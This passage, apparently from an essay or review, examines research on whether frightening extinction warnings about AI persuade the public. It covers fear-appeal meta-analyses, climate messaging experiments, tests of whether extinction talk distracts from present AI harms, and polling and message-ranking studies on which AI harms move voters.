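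Tannenbaum and colleagues also distinguished between how bad a message made an outcome sound and how likely it made the outcome seem for the listener. Messages that stressed only how bad it was changed attitudes and intentions but had no clear effect on behaviour, while messages that stressed both did change behaviour. This is a problem for advocates who say that extinction is very unlikely but would be terrible, because they describe a frightening outcome while removing the reason for listeners to think it will happen to them.

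Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which frightening messages backfired on average, even when they didn't mention a remedy. Some individual experiments did find that they backfired. In one, Smalec and Klingle tried to persuade people with bulimia to seek help. The frightening message did worse than the comparison message when they described getting help as difficult (d = −0.60), but far better when they described it as easy (d = 1.40). Only 22 people took part in each comparison, so the exact numbers mean little, but this is the pattern Witte would expect.

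Other researchers think the average is misleading. *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) argues that a fair test of the theory has to vary both threat and efficacy and measure what people do, rather than what they think or intend. It found only six studies that met this standard. In those studies, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31). *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* (Kok, Peters and colleagues, 2018) goes further. It concludes that the evidence doesn't support any positive effects of fear appeals, and that frightened people who can't cope with a threat react defensively.

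The critics are right that behaviour is harder to change than opinions. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference. But six studies are too few to settle the matter. The two sides also disagree less than their titles suggest. Both think that frightening people works best when they believe they can do something about the danger. When people don't believe this, Tannenbaum's team expects a smaller benefit, while Kok's team expects no benefit or some harm.

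### When one person can't remove the danger

Someone who hears a frightening message about tetanus can get vaccinated without anyone else's agreement, and afterwards they are safe. No one can protect themselves from superintelligence alone. If someone frightened by the risk writes to a senator, the letter works only if the senator listens, Congress passes a law, and other governments do something similar. The letter might be worth writing, but it almost certainly won't decide the outcome.

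The passenger can clearly write a letter, but to believe that writing one would help, they have to believe both that letters make a ban on superintelligence more likely and that a ban would prevent the disaster. Most health campaigns require only one such belief, because the person who takes the advice also removes the danger.

*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) combined 158 comparisons involving 19,736 people. Frightening messages had a larger effect when they said that the recommended action worked (d = 0.35) than when they didn't (d = 0.18). Telling people that they were capable of the action made almost no difference (d = 0.29 with the encouragement and 0.31 without it). Very few experiments have varied the two kinds of statement separately, so these results come mostly from comparing different studies. If this holds for AI, advocates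 shouldn't spend much time telling people how easy it is to write to a senator, and should instead explain why a ban could work and give examples of letters that changed a politician's mind.

About 80% of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín analysed were about health. The average effect was 0.55 for messages about cancer but only 0.06 for those about the environment or society, the closest topics to AI policy. The second figure rests on just 11 comparisons, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no reliable difference between topics in their data. Still, a warning about AI may not work as well as one about cancer. This doesn't show that a softer warning would do better, since the comparison groups in those studies mostly saw a milder message or nothing, and the frightening message still did very slightly better.

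Health and politics also differ in what counts as failure. Witte lists angry protests by people who live near a nuclear reactor among the ways of coping with fear instead of danger. That makes sense if the aim is for residents to follow safety instructions. But an advocate who wants a law to change might welcome an angry protest if it is peaceful and about the right thing. Likewise, avoiding the subject of skin cancer is bad for the person avoiding it, but a voter can avoid thinking about AI all year and still support a ban when a pollster or a candidate asks.

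Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals worked better when they asked for a single act, such as getting vaccinated, than when they asked for a permanent change of habits. This should help AI advocates, who can ask people to write one letter. The harder problem is that some advocates aren't confident in any remedy. One who puts the chance of extinction at 95% can't honestly promise people that writing to their senators will prevent it. Whether such a bleak message motivates or discourages people is unknown, because experimenters usually recommend actions that work.

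### Frightening people about the climate

Climate campaigners have debated whether to soften their warnings for longer than AI campaigners have, and the danger they describe also requires governments to act. One well-known experiment seems to favour softening. In *Apocalypse Soon?*, Feinberg and Willer (2011) proposed that many people believe the world is just, orderly and stable. A forecast of catastrophe contradicts this belief, and people can protect it by deciding that global warming isn't real. A warning of extinction from AI should conflict with the belief even more, since babies and people who have never used a computer would die along with everyone else.

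*Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, a release from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a study in which Feinberg and Willer first measured how strongly 97 undergraduates at the University of California, Berkeley, believed in a just world. The students then read a news article about global warming. Half read a version that ended with apocalyptic consequences, and the other half read one that ended with possible solutions, such as technologies to reduce carbon emissions. Another release from the association, *Global warming warnings can backfire*, reports that students who read about solutions were more open to believing in global warming and had more faith in science.

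Feinberg and Willer's second experiment had only 45 participants, recruited online. Half unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the other half unscrambled sentences with the opposite meaning, according to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*. The task was meant to strengthen or weaken their belief in a just world before the researchers measured how sceptical they were about climate change.

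Feinberg and Willer concluded that less dire messages might persuade more people, but their first experiment varied whether the articles offered a solution, which is different from varying how bad the problem was. A decade later, in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021), they and their co-authors wrote that dire messages with a solution had reduced scepticism among people who believed strongly in a just world, and dire messages without one had increased it. If that is right, an advocate can describe the danger in full as long as they then describe a way out. They also acknowledged that the original experiments were too small to be reliable and that public opinion about the climate had shifted since. An advocate probably shouldn't change a message in either direction because of those experiments.

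In a much larger experiment published in 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu, Kim Doell and some 250 colleagues tested 11 messages and exercises on nearly 60,000 people in 63 countries. One was a message of doom, meant to make people feel bad about the climate. It raised people's willingness to share climate information on social media by about 12%, more than any of the others. But belief in climate change rose most, though only by about 2%, when people thought about how it would affect them and the place where they lived. None of the 11 approaches made people do more of a tedious task that got real trees planted, and several made them do less.

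Members of the team, writing for Resilience, describe someone who has decided that everybody is doomed and spends election day on the couch posting catastrophic memes, and they say this is pretty much what they found. That seems a fair description of the doom message's effect, but the cheerful messages didn't get people to act either. Sharing also has some value for an advocate. A listener who passes on an extinction warning has done more than one who agrees with a mild warning and forgets it, even if neither ever writes to a senator.

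People may also react differently to different kinds of fear. *Climate policy support is linked to emotions* (2026) describes a study led by Sarah Gradidge, a psychologist at Anglia Ruskin University. Her team asked 418 people in the UK how strongly they currently felt each of ten emotions and how much they supported policies such as higher taxes on fossil fuels. People who felt afraid supported the policies more, while those who felt dread, which the researchers describe as an overwhelming fear combined with a sense of inevitability, supported them less.

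Gradidge's team didn't show anyone a message, so they didn't test whether softer ones work better, though her recommendation to evoke "manageable levels of fear" sounds like advice to soften. They measured passing moods, which may have had nothing to do with the climate. Dread might reduce support for climate policies, or people who are already pessimistic about politics might feel more dread and expect less from new taxes. If dread does reduce support, an advocate could make disaster sound less inevitable without softening its stated severity. "There's a one-in-five chance that AI kills everyone, and we can still stop it" is a severe warning, but it doesn't present disaster as inevitable, as "We're all going to die and nobody will do anything" does.

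### A fearful, a hopeful and a mixed article about AI

Johanna Roniger tested these ideas with messages about AI in an experiment for her master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems might cause a catastrophe if someone misused them or people lost control of them. The fear article dealt only with the risks. The hope article emphasised promising efforts to reduce them. The mixed article began with fear and moved on to hope. Participants then reported what they had felt while reading and answered questions about AI.

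| What Roniger measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Perceived existential risk | Highest after the fear article, then the mixed one, then the hope one |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | Higher than in the control group after all three articles, with no significant difference between them |
| Support for a six-month pause in some AI development | Highest after the fear article |
| Intention to read or talk about AI risk | Slightly higher after the fear and hope articles than in the control group |

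The fear article changed opinions most at the extremes. On a 7-point scale, 9% of its readers called the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. Its readers were also only a third as likely as the control group to call the risk "extremely low". If frightening people about AI mostly made them deny the danger, more readers should have chosen "extremely low".

Readers found the fear article less credible than the others, which partly offset its effect on how much risk they saw, but its readers still saw the most risk. An advocate who cares only about making people see the danger would choose it, though a speaker who will address the same audience again might care more about credibility.

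The results for regulation are more encouraging for advocates who prefer a hopeful tone. Roniger asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Average support was highest after the hope article, although the lead was small enough to be due to chance. Roniger attributes this result at least partly to the article's readers finding it more credible and expecting regulation to be more effective. This fits Witte's model, since people were more willing to support a response they thought would work. Feeling hopeful didn't explain the readers' support, and people who felt more afraid tended to support regulation more, whichever article they had read.

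Hope had the opposite effect on support for a pause, which was lower among people who felt more hopeful and higher among people who felt more afraid. One explanation is that the hope article described work that other people were already doing. Readers who hear that competent people are dealing with a problem may reasonably conclude that there's no need to stop everything. Advocates who want an agency may therefore need to offer a different kind of hope from advocates who want to halt the development of superintelligence. Those who want a halt should say that the disaster is preventable without suggesting that someone is already preventing it.

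Readers of the hope article also perceived less risk than readers of the fear article did. An advocate who dwells on the safety efforts described in the hope article, but expects them to fail, would therefore be softening the warning.

Roniger asks readers to treat her results with caution. The study was her first of this kind, and she had one summer to write it up. She says she tested too many things without solid hypotheses and had trouble choosing the right statistical analyses. When researchers test many things at once, some differences will look significant by chance.

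A reader from the Existential Risk Observatory, the group behind the American and Dutch study of news articles and videos, pointed out a further problem with Roniger's study, which used one article for each emotional tone. Any other difference between the articles could have produced the results. The hope article might have been better written, or contained one especially convincing example. Roniger wrote all three herself to keep them similar, and she asked readers about their emotions to check that the articles had the intended effect. Those answers don't fully solve the problem, because she couldn't randomly assign people to feel afraid or to believe in regulation. Someone who already liked regulation would probably have said both that it would work and that they supported it. A better experiment would use perhaps ten articles of each kind and vary the severity of the danger separately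 from the promise of a remedy.

### Reminders of death

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that a phrase like "everyone dies" triggers psychological defences against thinking about death, and that most people will dismiss it. They rely on terror management theory, the idea that people reminded of death protect themselves from anxiety by defending their self-esteem and worldview.

The theory's proponents distinguish an immediate reaction, in which people dispute the information to avoid thinking about death, from a slower one, in which they try to feel better about themselves and pursue long-term goals. Someone who hears about lung cancer might at first insist that their grandfather smoked until he was ninety, then start exercising a week later. A reminder of death could therefore make a message less persuasive initially but more persuasive later.

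Tannenbaum and colleagues checked these predictions against their collection of experiments, in which 89 of the 248 messages explicitly mentioned death. When researchers measured the effect on the same day, messages that mentioned death had an average effect of 0.16, compared with 0.34 for other messages. When they waited more than two weeks, the figures were 0.35 and 0.46. The differences were within the margins of error, so Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that the data didn't support the theory.

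That may be slightly too dismissive. The margins for the two same-day figures barely overlap, and the messages that mentioned death did seem to work better after a delay, as the theory predicts. The experiments also differed in many other ways, so mentioning death may not explain the difference. But even on the same day, messages that mentioned death persuaded people on average. The argument from Trippenbach and colleagues requires that mentioning death make most people reject the message, not just make it somewhat less effective at first. These experiments give no sign of such widespread rejection.

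The theory also predicts that people will resist a message about death if it asks them to give up something that makes them feel good about themselves, such as a suntan or a reputation for fast driving. In such cases, the average effect of messages that mentioned death was slightly negative (−0.11), but the true effect could easily be zero. If this kind of resistance is real, it might matter when an advocate speaks to people who take pride in building AI, but most of the general public don't have much self-esteem invested in superintelligence.

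Independent attempts to repeat the theory's main findings have also gone badly. In Many Labs 4, published in 2022, more than a dozen laboratories tried to reproduce a classic result in which Americans who had just thought about their own death became more favourable to a writer who praised the United States over one who criticised it. They couldn't, even when proponents of the theory had advised them on the procedure. Defenders replied that some laboratories had tested too few people. The result may still be real under some conditions, but advocates shouldn't rely on it when deciding what to tell the public.

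Extinction could still be a special case. A smoker who thinks about death can take comfort in the children or the work that will outlast them, and an extinction warning removes that comfort, which none of the health messages did. On the other hand, people may care more about a threat to their families than about one to themselves. In a small 1965 experiment that Tannenbaum and colleagues include, a frightening message about a threat to the listener's family moved attitudes strongly in the intended direction (d = 0.84), while one about a threat to the listener moved them in the opposite direction (d = −0.52). Each comparison involved only 28 men, so the experiment should be repeated with a few thousand people and a warning about AI.

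## Whether extinction warnings reduce concern about present harms

Critics say that extinction warnings distract people from harms that AI is already causing, such as biased hiring software. That possibility gives some advocates a reason to soften their warnings, because someone who fears extinction may also care about present harms and not want others to forget them.

The best-known version of the complaint that extinction warnings distract from present harms is an editorial that the journal *Nature* published in June 2023, soon after the Center for AI Safety's statement, under the headline "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) identify two further complaints in the editorial, that talk of doomsday weakens calls for regulation by encouraging countries to race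 each other to develop AI, and that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate about what to regulate. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and their co-authors, who think extinction by a rogue AI is extremely unlikely, explained that the warnings might distract because people and institutions have finite attention, and people take cues from one another about where to direct it.

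In Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute said that discussing hypothetical existential risks distracts both the public and regulators. These are separate claims. Suppose a screening program that marks down older people has just rejected an older applicant for a job. After hearing that AI has a one-in-five chance of killing everyone, the applicant might care less about the screening program. Or the applicant might care just as much, but a senator who could have held a hearing on hiring software might hold one on superintelligence instead. An experiment can test whether the applicant's concern falls, but not what the senator will do.

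### Ratings of present harms after reading about existential risk

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments with 10,800 people to test whether extinction warnings reduce individuals' concern about present harms. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses before each experiment.

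Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to four groups. One group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI's existential risks, another read five about its present harms, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep them consistent.

Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. In Study 1, they rated AI's capability to bring each about, but the question's wording, how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a problem, mixed capability with likelihood. In Study 2, participants therefore rated separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In Study 3, they rated capability, likelihood and impact. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the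 ratings.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
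| AI's capability to cause present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses. Even if all of them were false, three or four would probably pass that threshold by chance, so adjusting for the number of tests raises the P value.

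The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing existential risks. Six of the seven ratings of present harms also rose, although only the rise in Study 1 was clearly more than chance. If the headlines had distracted people from present harms, those ratings should have fallen.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 in how significant people thought present harms would be. Its adjusted P value is too close to 0.05 to justify dismissing the result on that basis alone. The fall might be real, since misinformation may seem less significant to someone who has just read about human extinction. But Study 3 asked more people the same question and found a slight rise. Everyone in Study 3 also rated every statement, whereas each person in Study 2 rated only one present harm, chosen at random. The P value in Study 3 implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so the headlines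 are unlikely to have lowered the rating by more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale.

Participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, which makes sense because some present harms are already happening. More surprisingly, they rated the impact of the two about equally. Someone who vividly imagined everyone dying would probably rate that as more significant than biased software. Participants may have given high scores to everything, or the headlines and questions may not have made them picture extinction vividly. If they didn't picture it, an advocate who says AI could kill "all of us" might affect people differently.

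Rating scales also don't make people choose between concerns. Someone can rate both extinction and job losses a 9, but time spent writing to a senator about one can't be spent on the other. A stricter test would make people choose which problem to read about or give money to. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to rank outcomes and to say whether they supported a petition for responsible AI development and would sign it, but their article focuses on the ratings and gives no figures for the rankings or the petition. Five headlines are also much less exposure than the months of coverage campaigners hope for. Hoes described the finding cautiously to the University of Zurich, saying that talk about distant dangers doesn't automatically make people less alert to current ones.

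Still, these large experiments were designed to detect whether extinction warnings distract people from present harms, and they found no consistent sign of it. Advocates have little reason to fear that a plain extinction warning will make a general audience care less about present harms, such as those from hiring software.

### Whether present harms distract from extinction

Advocates who soften their message by talking about present harms instead of extinction need to answer the reverse question of whether hearing about present harms makes people worry less about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi collected relevant data, because one of their groups read only headlines about present harms and every group rated existential risks. Their article includes a chart of each group's average ratings in Study 3, but the text has no estimate of how the headlines about present harms changed the ratings of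 existential risks. The data are in a public archive, so another researcher could calculate this fairly easily, but nobody seems to have published an estimate or run another experiment on the question.

Extinction warnings present AI as very powerful, which could make other harms seem more plausible too. Warnings about present harms might well affect concern about extinction differently, because some of those harms make AI look incompetent. A listener who hears that chatbots invent facts may conclude that such a clumsy technology couldn't kill anyone, as someone who had a problem with Siri did in 2023. Warnings about lost jobs don't have this drawback, because they present AI as able to do people's work.

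### News articles and general attitudes to AI

Other experiments have measured how messages change general attitudes to AI, and the shortest messages had small effects. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, showed some Americans a sentence saying that AI brings many dangers, will disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 55% among those who read it, 58% among people who read no such message, and 59% among those who read a sentence about AI's promise.

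Researchers at Georgia State University tested the effect of whole news articles in an experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025. They surveyed 3,165 Americans in May 2024 and gave all of them a brief definition of AI. One group then read a 426-word mock news article about AI's benefits for jobs, health care, public safety and education. Another read an article of similar length about risks in the same areas, and the control group read only the definition. The table shows how much each article shifted average answers on seven-point scales, compared with the control group.

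| Question | Benefits article | Risks article |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be good for jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life? | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Do you support further development of AI? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| How important is federal regulation of AI? | No clear change | +0.21 |
| Should scientists understand the problems before releasing more AI? | No clear change | +0.31 |

The risks article changed opinions at least twice as much as the benefits article. It covered familiar worries such as surveillance and students who no longer learn to write, so an advocate can apparently raise support for regulation without mentioning extinction. No group read an article devoted to extinction, so it is unknown whether a warning about it would have raised support further.

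The differences may be somewhat exaggerated. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read. This rule therefore removed careless participants only from the groups that read articles, and careful people may have different opinions about AI.

The risks article also made people 0.22 points more inclined to say that science creates new problems instead of solving old ones. Worry about AI seems to have spread to a related subject, much as worry about existential risk seems to have spread to present harms in Hoes and Gilardi's first study. This spread would be unexpected if people had a fixed amount of worry to divide up.

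### Competition for hearings and money

Extinction warnings could crowd out present harms in politics even if no voter cared less about those harms, because lawmakers and funders face stricter limits than voters do. A committee can hold only so many hearings, and a foundation can spend each dollar only once.

When Hoes and Gilardi's article came out, Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who co-writes the newsletter *AI Snake Oil*, wrote that "I was wrong about the distraction argument", though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished individual opinions, which Hoes and Gilardi had studied, from the coalitions of advocates who influence policy, and thought that events hadn't borne out the worry about coalitions either. In his view, people who work on AI safety and people who work on AI ethics had often benefited from each other's efforts since 2023, despite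 being generally unwilling to work together. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recalls the computer scientist Scott Aaronson saying that the two communities "despise each other".

Narayanan's main example was President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more speculative dangers. Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had complained that month that putting hypothetical existential harms first shifts money and legislative attention. She still called the order "quite comprehensive".

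The AI Safety Summit that the British government held a few days later fits the distraction claim better. Of its four roundtables on risks, three covered subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers explained that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle bias and misinformation. That may have been a sensible division of labour, but it still left fewer roundtables for present harms.

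Groups that work on present harms didn't obviously lose funding when extinction was in the news. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League about $110,000 a year in a 2021 grant and about $440,000 a year in an August 2023 grant. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced that they would give more than $200 million for work on present harms. But ChatGPT had drawn more attention to every question about AI, and these groups might have received even more if nobody had been talking about extinction.

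The same problem weakens the evidence on the other side. Swoboda and colleagues examined the claim that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment. Funding for generative AI had risen almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT was the simpler explanation. They added that more investment could fund work on both present and future dangers. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Critics may suspect him of bias, but they would still have to show that the warnings caused the investment.

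AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) reports that the funder Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research. People harmed by biased software lost out only if Open Philanthropy would otherwise have spent some of that money on them. It might instead have chosen a cause unrelated to AI.

The dispute about institutions has continued since Hoes and Gilardi published their results. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that their findings count against a simple version of the claim that extinction warnings make individuals less concerned about present harms, but leave open how the warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) criticises a speech that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, gave in Geneva in July 2026.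 Guterres called on countries to align how they test AI systems and measure risk. Orembo says this assumes that countries already agree on what safety is. If they don't, the most influential countries may decide which harms get measured. Softer warnings wouldn't necessarily help, since those countries could also overlook African harms while concentrating on their own job losses.

If extinction warnings do draw some attention away from present harms, whether that is a good reason to soften them depends on how likely the speaker thinks extinction is. *Nature and the machines*, a reply to *Nature*'s 2023 editorial, objects that the editorial failed to consider the consequences of being wrong. If people follow the editorial's advice and the danger turns out to be real, they will have stopped discussing it when they could still have prevented it. An advocate who puts the chance of extinction at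 one in five, but keeps quiet so that people will pay attention to harms from hiring software, is neglecting what they consider a far more important problem. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million would have much less reason to object to the editorial's advice.

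## Which AI harms people say would move them to act

Voters who believe warnings that AI could cause human extinction may still vote based on other issues, such as the price of groceries. Advocates who want new laws therefore care about salience, meaning how high people rank an issue among their concerns. The online magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. According to Jain, who directs the magazine's political polling, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

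Voters who expected extinction were hardly more likely than anyone else to put AI in their top two. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two, while only about 2% thought it was likely and included AI. So roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction included AI, compared with one in eighteen of everyone else. The percentages are rounded, so the real gap could be somewhat larger or smaller. Still, it seems an advocate could convince someone that AI will probably kill everyone without changing what that person votes about.

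A milder subject might not do better. Only 6% named AI in the same poll, even though many voters thought it could cause mass unemployment. Some of those voters may have named the economy instead, an answer that wouldn't occur to someone worried about extinction. People give low priority even to dangers they expect to affect them personally. In an older Quinnipiac poll reported by Time, 66% of voters were concerned that climate change would harm them or their families, but only a tiny fraction ranked it as their top priority.

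Jain thinks a danger stays theoretical for voters until they see it in their own lives, and that their opinions can then change quickly. For example, voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where workers are already most exposed to AI. Jain compares this to abortion, where polls gave little sign of how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it. This is discouraging for advocates who fear extinction, because voters can't experience extinction before deciding that it matters.

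The Argument ran its poll before Coxon's resignation and the warnings that followed, so more voters may rank AI highly now. The polls from that autumn mostly covered one danger at a time, and the answers depended heavily on the question.

| Poll | Question, in substance | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Is AI likely to cause human extinction? | 27% said it was |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
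| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Which concerns you more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents harming it? | 52% humans, 33% AI agents |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | How important is it that the government keeps AI under human control? | About 80% extremely or very |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | How important is it that the government protects workers? | About 80% extremely or very |

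In the AP-NORC poll described in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. People rated jobs and human control of AI as about equally important, which doesn't suggest that they find control too remote to care about. But keeping AI under human control is a much milder phrase than "AI could kill everyone", and someone could support it while thinking only of self-driving cars.

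Naming a danger can also inflate concern about it. In 2023, YouGov found that 43% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race, but larger shares were concerned about several particular causes of it, including AI. Taken literally, these answers are inconsistent, since anyone worried that AI will end humanity is worried about humanity ending.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) included AI among seven "top issues" and asked registered voters which party would handle each one better. On AI, 16% had no opinion, compared with 4% to 6% on the other issues. In the same poll, 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails on AI. Voters can express that preference in a September poll without thinking about AI again before the election.

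### Eighteen messages in competition

The main evidence for talking about jobs and children instead of extinction comes from Trippenbach and colleagues, who tested messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They used 18 messages, three on each of six themes, to find out which would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. They recruited people through five online panels and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election.

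The poll used a technique called maximum difference scaling. Each of the 1,063 respondents answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. Each message therefore appeared about 3,540 times.

The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people picked it as worst from the number of times they picked it as best, then divide by the number of times it appeared. Suppose an invented message, "A machine may take your daughter's first job," appears 3,540 times, and people pick it as best 1,200 times and as worst 600 times. Its score is (1,200 − 600) ÷ 3,540, or about 0.17. Scores run from −1, if everyone who sees the message picks it as worst, to 1, if everyone picks it as best. If people chose at random, they would pick each message as best in a quarter of its appearances and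 as worst in another quarter, so every score would be about zero.

| Theme | Overall result | Groups that stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest | Strong among people aged 65 and over |
| Children | High for all three messages | Strong among women and people aged 65 and over |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Strongest among Trump voters and the oldest people |
| Inequality | Low | Strong among people aged 25 to 34 |
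| Mental health | Low, mostly because of one message | Stronger among people aged 35 to 44 |
| Existential risk | Lowest | Fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24 |

The message "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore" lowered the mental health theme's average score, which would otherwise have been zero. For jobs and children, messages that stated a risk did better than ones that told a story or appealed to what other people think. Advocates who raise these themes therefore have no reason to be vague about the danger.

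The paper's abstract overstates the result when it calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". People aged 18 to 24 preferred it to two other themes, though it came last or second to last in most groups. An advocate who has only one sentence and wants the most people to call it compelling should probably talk about jobs.

Trippenbach and colleagues give sensible reasons for choosing this method. When people rate messages one at a time, many give high marks to everything, and some are harsher than others. Choosing a best and a worst prevents both problems and is easier than ranking 18 messages. They also argue that it resembles life, where people have to decide what to care about most. They kept the messages similar in length so that a theme wouldn't win because its messages were longer. Each message also appeared often enough that chance has little effect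 on its score. The margin of error on our invented message's score would be a little over 0.02, or slightly more allowing for the same people seeing it several times.

### What a ranking leaves out

Respondents pick one best message and one worst in every question, so the 18 scores always average zero. If the messages about jobs and children score above zero, at least one other must score below zero, even if every message tested would persuade people to act.

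The gap between two scores can also be misleading. Suppose 12% of people would write to a senator after reading about jobs, and 11% after reading about extinction. If all respondents could sense that difference, they would prefer the jobs message whenever the two appeared together. The scores might be far apart even though the extinction message would produce almost as many letters.

Averages are also a poor guide to what moves the few people who do most of the work in a campaign. If 5% of respondents would give up their weekends to prevent extinction, and the other 95% always picked the extinction messages as worst, those messages would score terribly but still bring in most of the volunteers. Trippenbach and colleagues write that warnings of mortal danger moved everyone in the AI safety community to act. They infer that such people are unusual, which is probably true, but a movement may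 need only a few million of them.

The test had no control group, so it can't show whether reading about extinction made people more or less willing to act than reading nothing. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that building a popular movement around catastrophic risks might be counterproductive. To support that, they would have to show that people who read an extinction message did less than people who didn't, or that they turned against regulation. The extinction message came last, behind messages about jobs and children, but it could still have made people much more willing to act.

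No one in the test actually signed a petition or contacted a representative, either. Respondents were predicting what would move them, which people do badly, as the decoy argument about music showed. In focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues ran, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Job loss could therefore rank first in the test and still lead few people to write to their senators.

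Three messages are also a small sample of what an advocate might say about a subject. One odd sentence about a therapist made mental health look unpopular, and a badly chosen sentence about extinction could have done the same for existential risk. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a few of the possible messages. They also made the themes compete, whereas an advocate could mention both job loss and extinction in a short conversation.

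The researchers work for organisations with a professional interest in public campaigns or policy, and they present the test as validating an argument they had already made. But they worry about extinction themselves and had no obvious wish for it to rank last. Someone without a stake in the answer could settle much of this by running a survey experiment that ends by offering every participant the same real petition.

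Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, but remained very rare. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when news spread of the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had confided in a chatbot. Searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply at the same time. News of his death apparently led people to look up regulation, which the 2023 statement had not done even though the heads of the leading AI companies signed it. But Trippenbach and colleagues warn that searches are volatile and don't reliably predict sustained action. Also, one event was a news story about a particular boy and the other was a one-sentence statement, so the comparison can't show whether people responded to the type of harm or to the way they heard about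 it.

### Other lists of worries

Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and psychology, surveyed 403 Americans in the same month and got a different order. *What concerns people about AI?*, by Travis M., reports that participants rated 16 concerns separately, from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). Misinformation ranked first, followed by scams, authoritarian control and jobs. Gradually handing over decisions to AIs ranked seventh, superintelligence thirteenth, relationships with AIs fifteenth, and the possibility that AIs suffer last. The list didn't include children's safety, so we can't compare that result.

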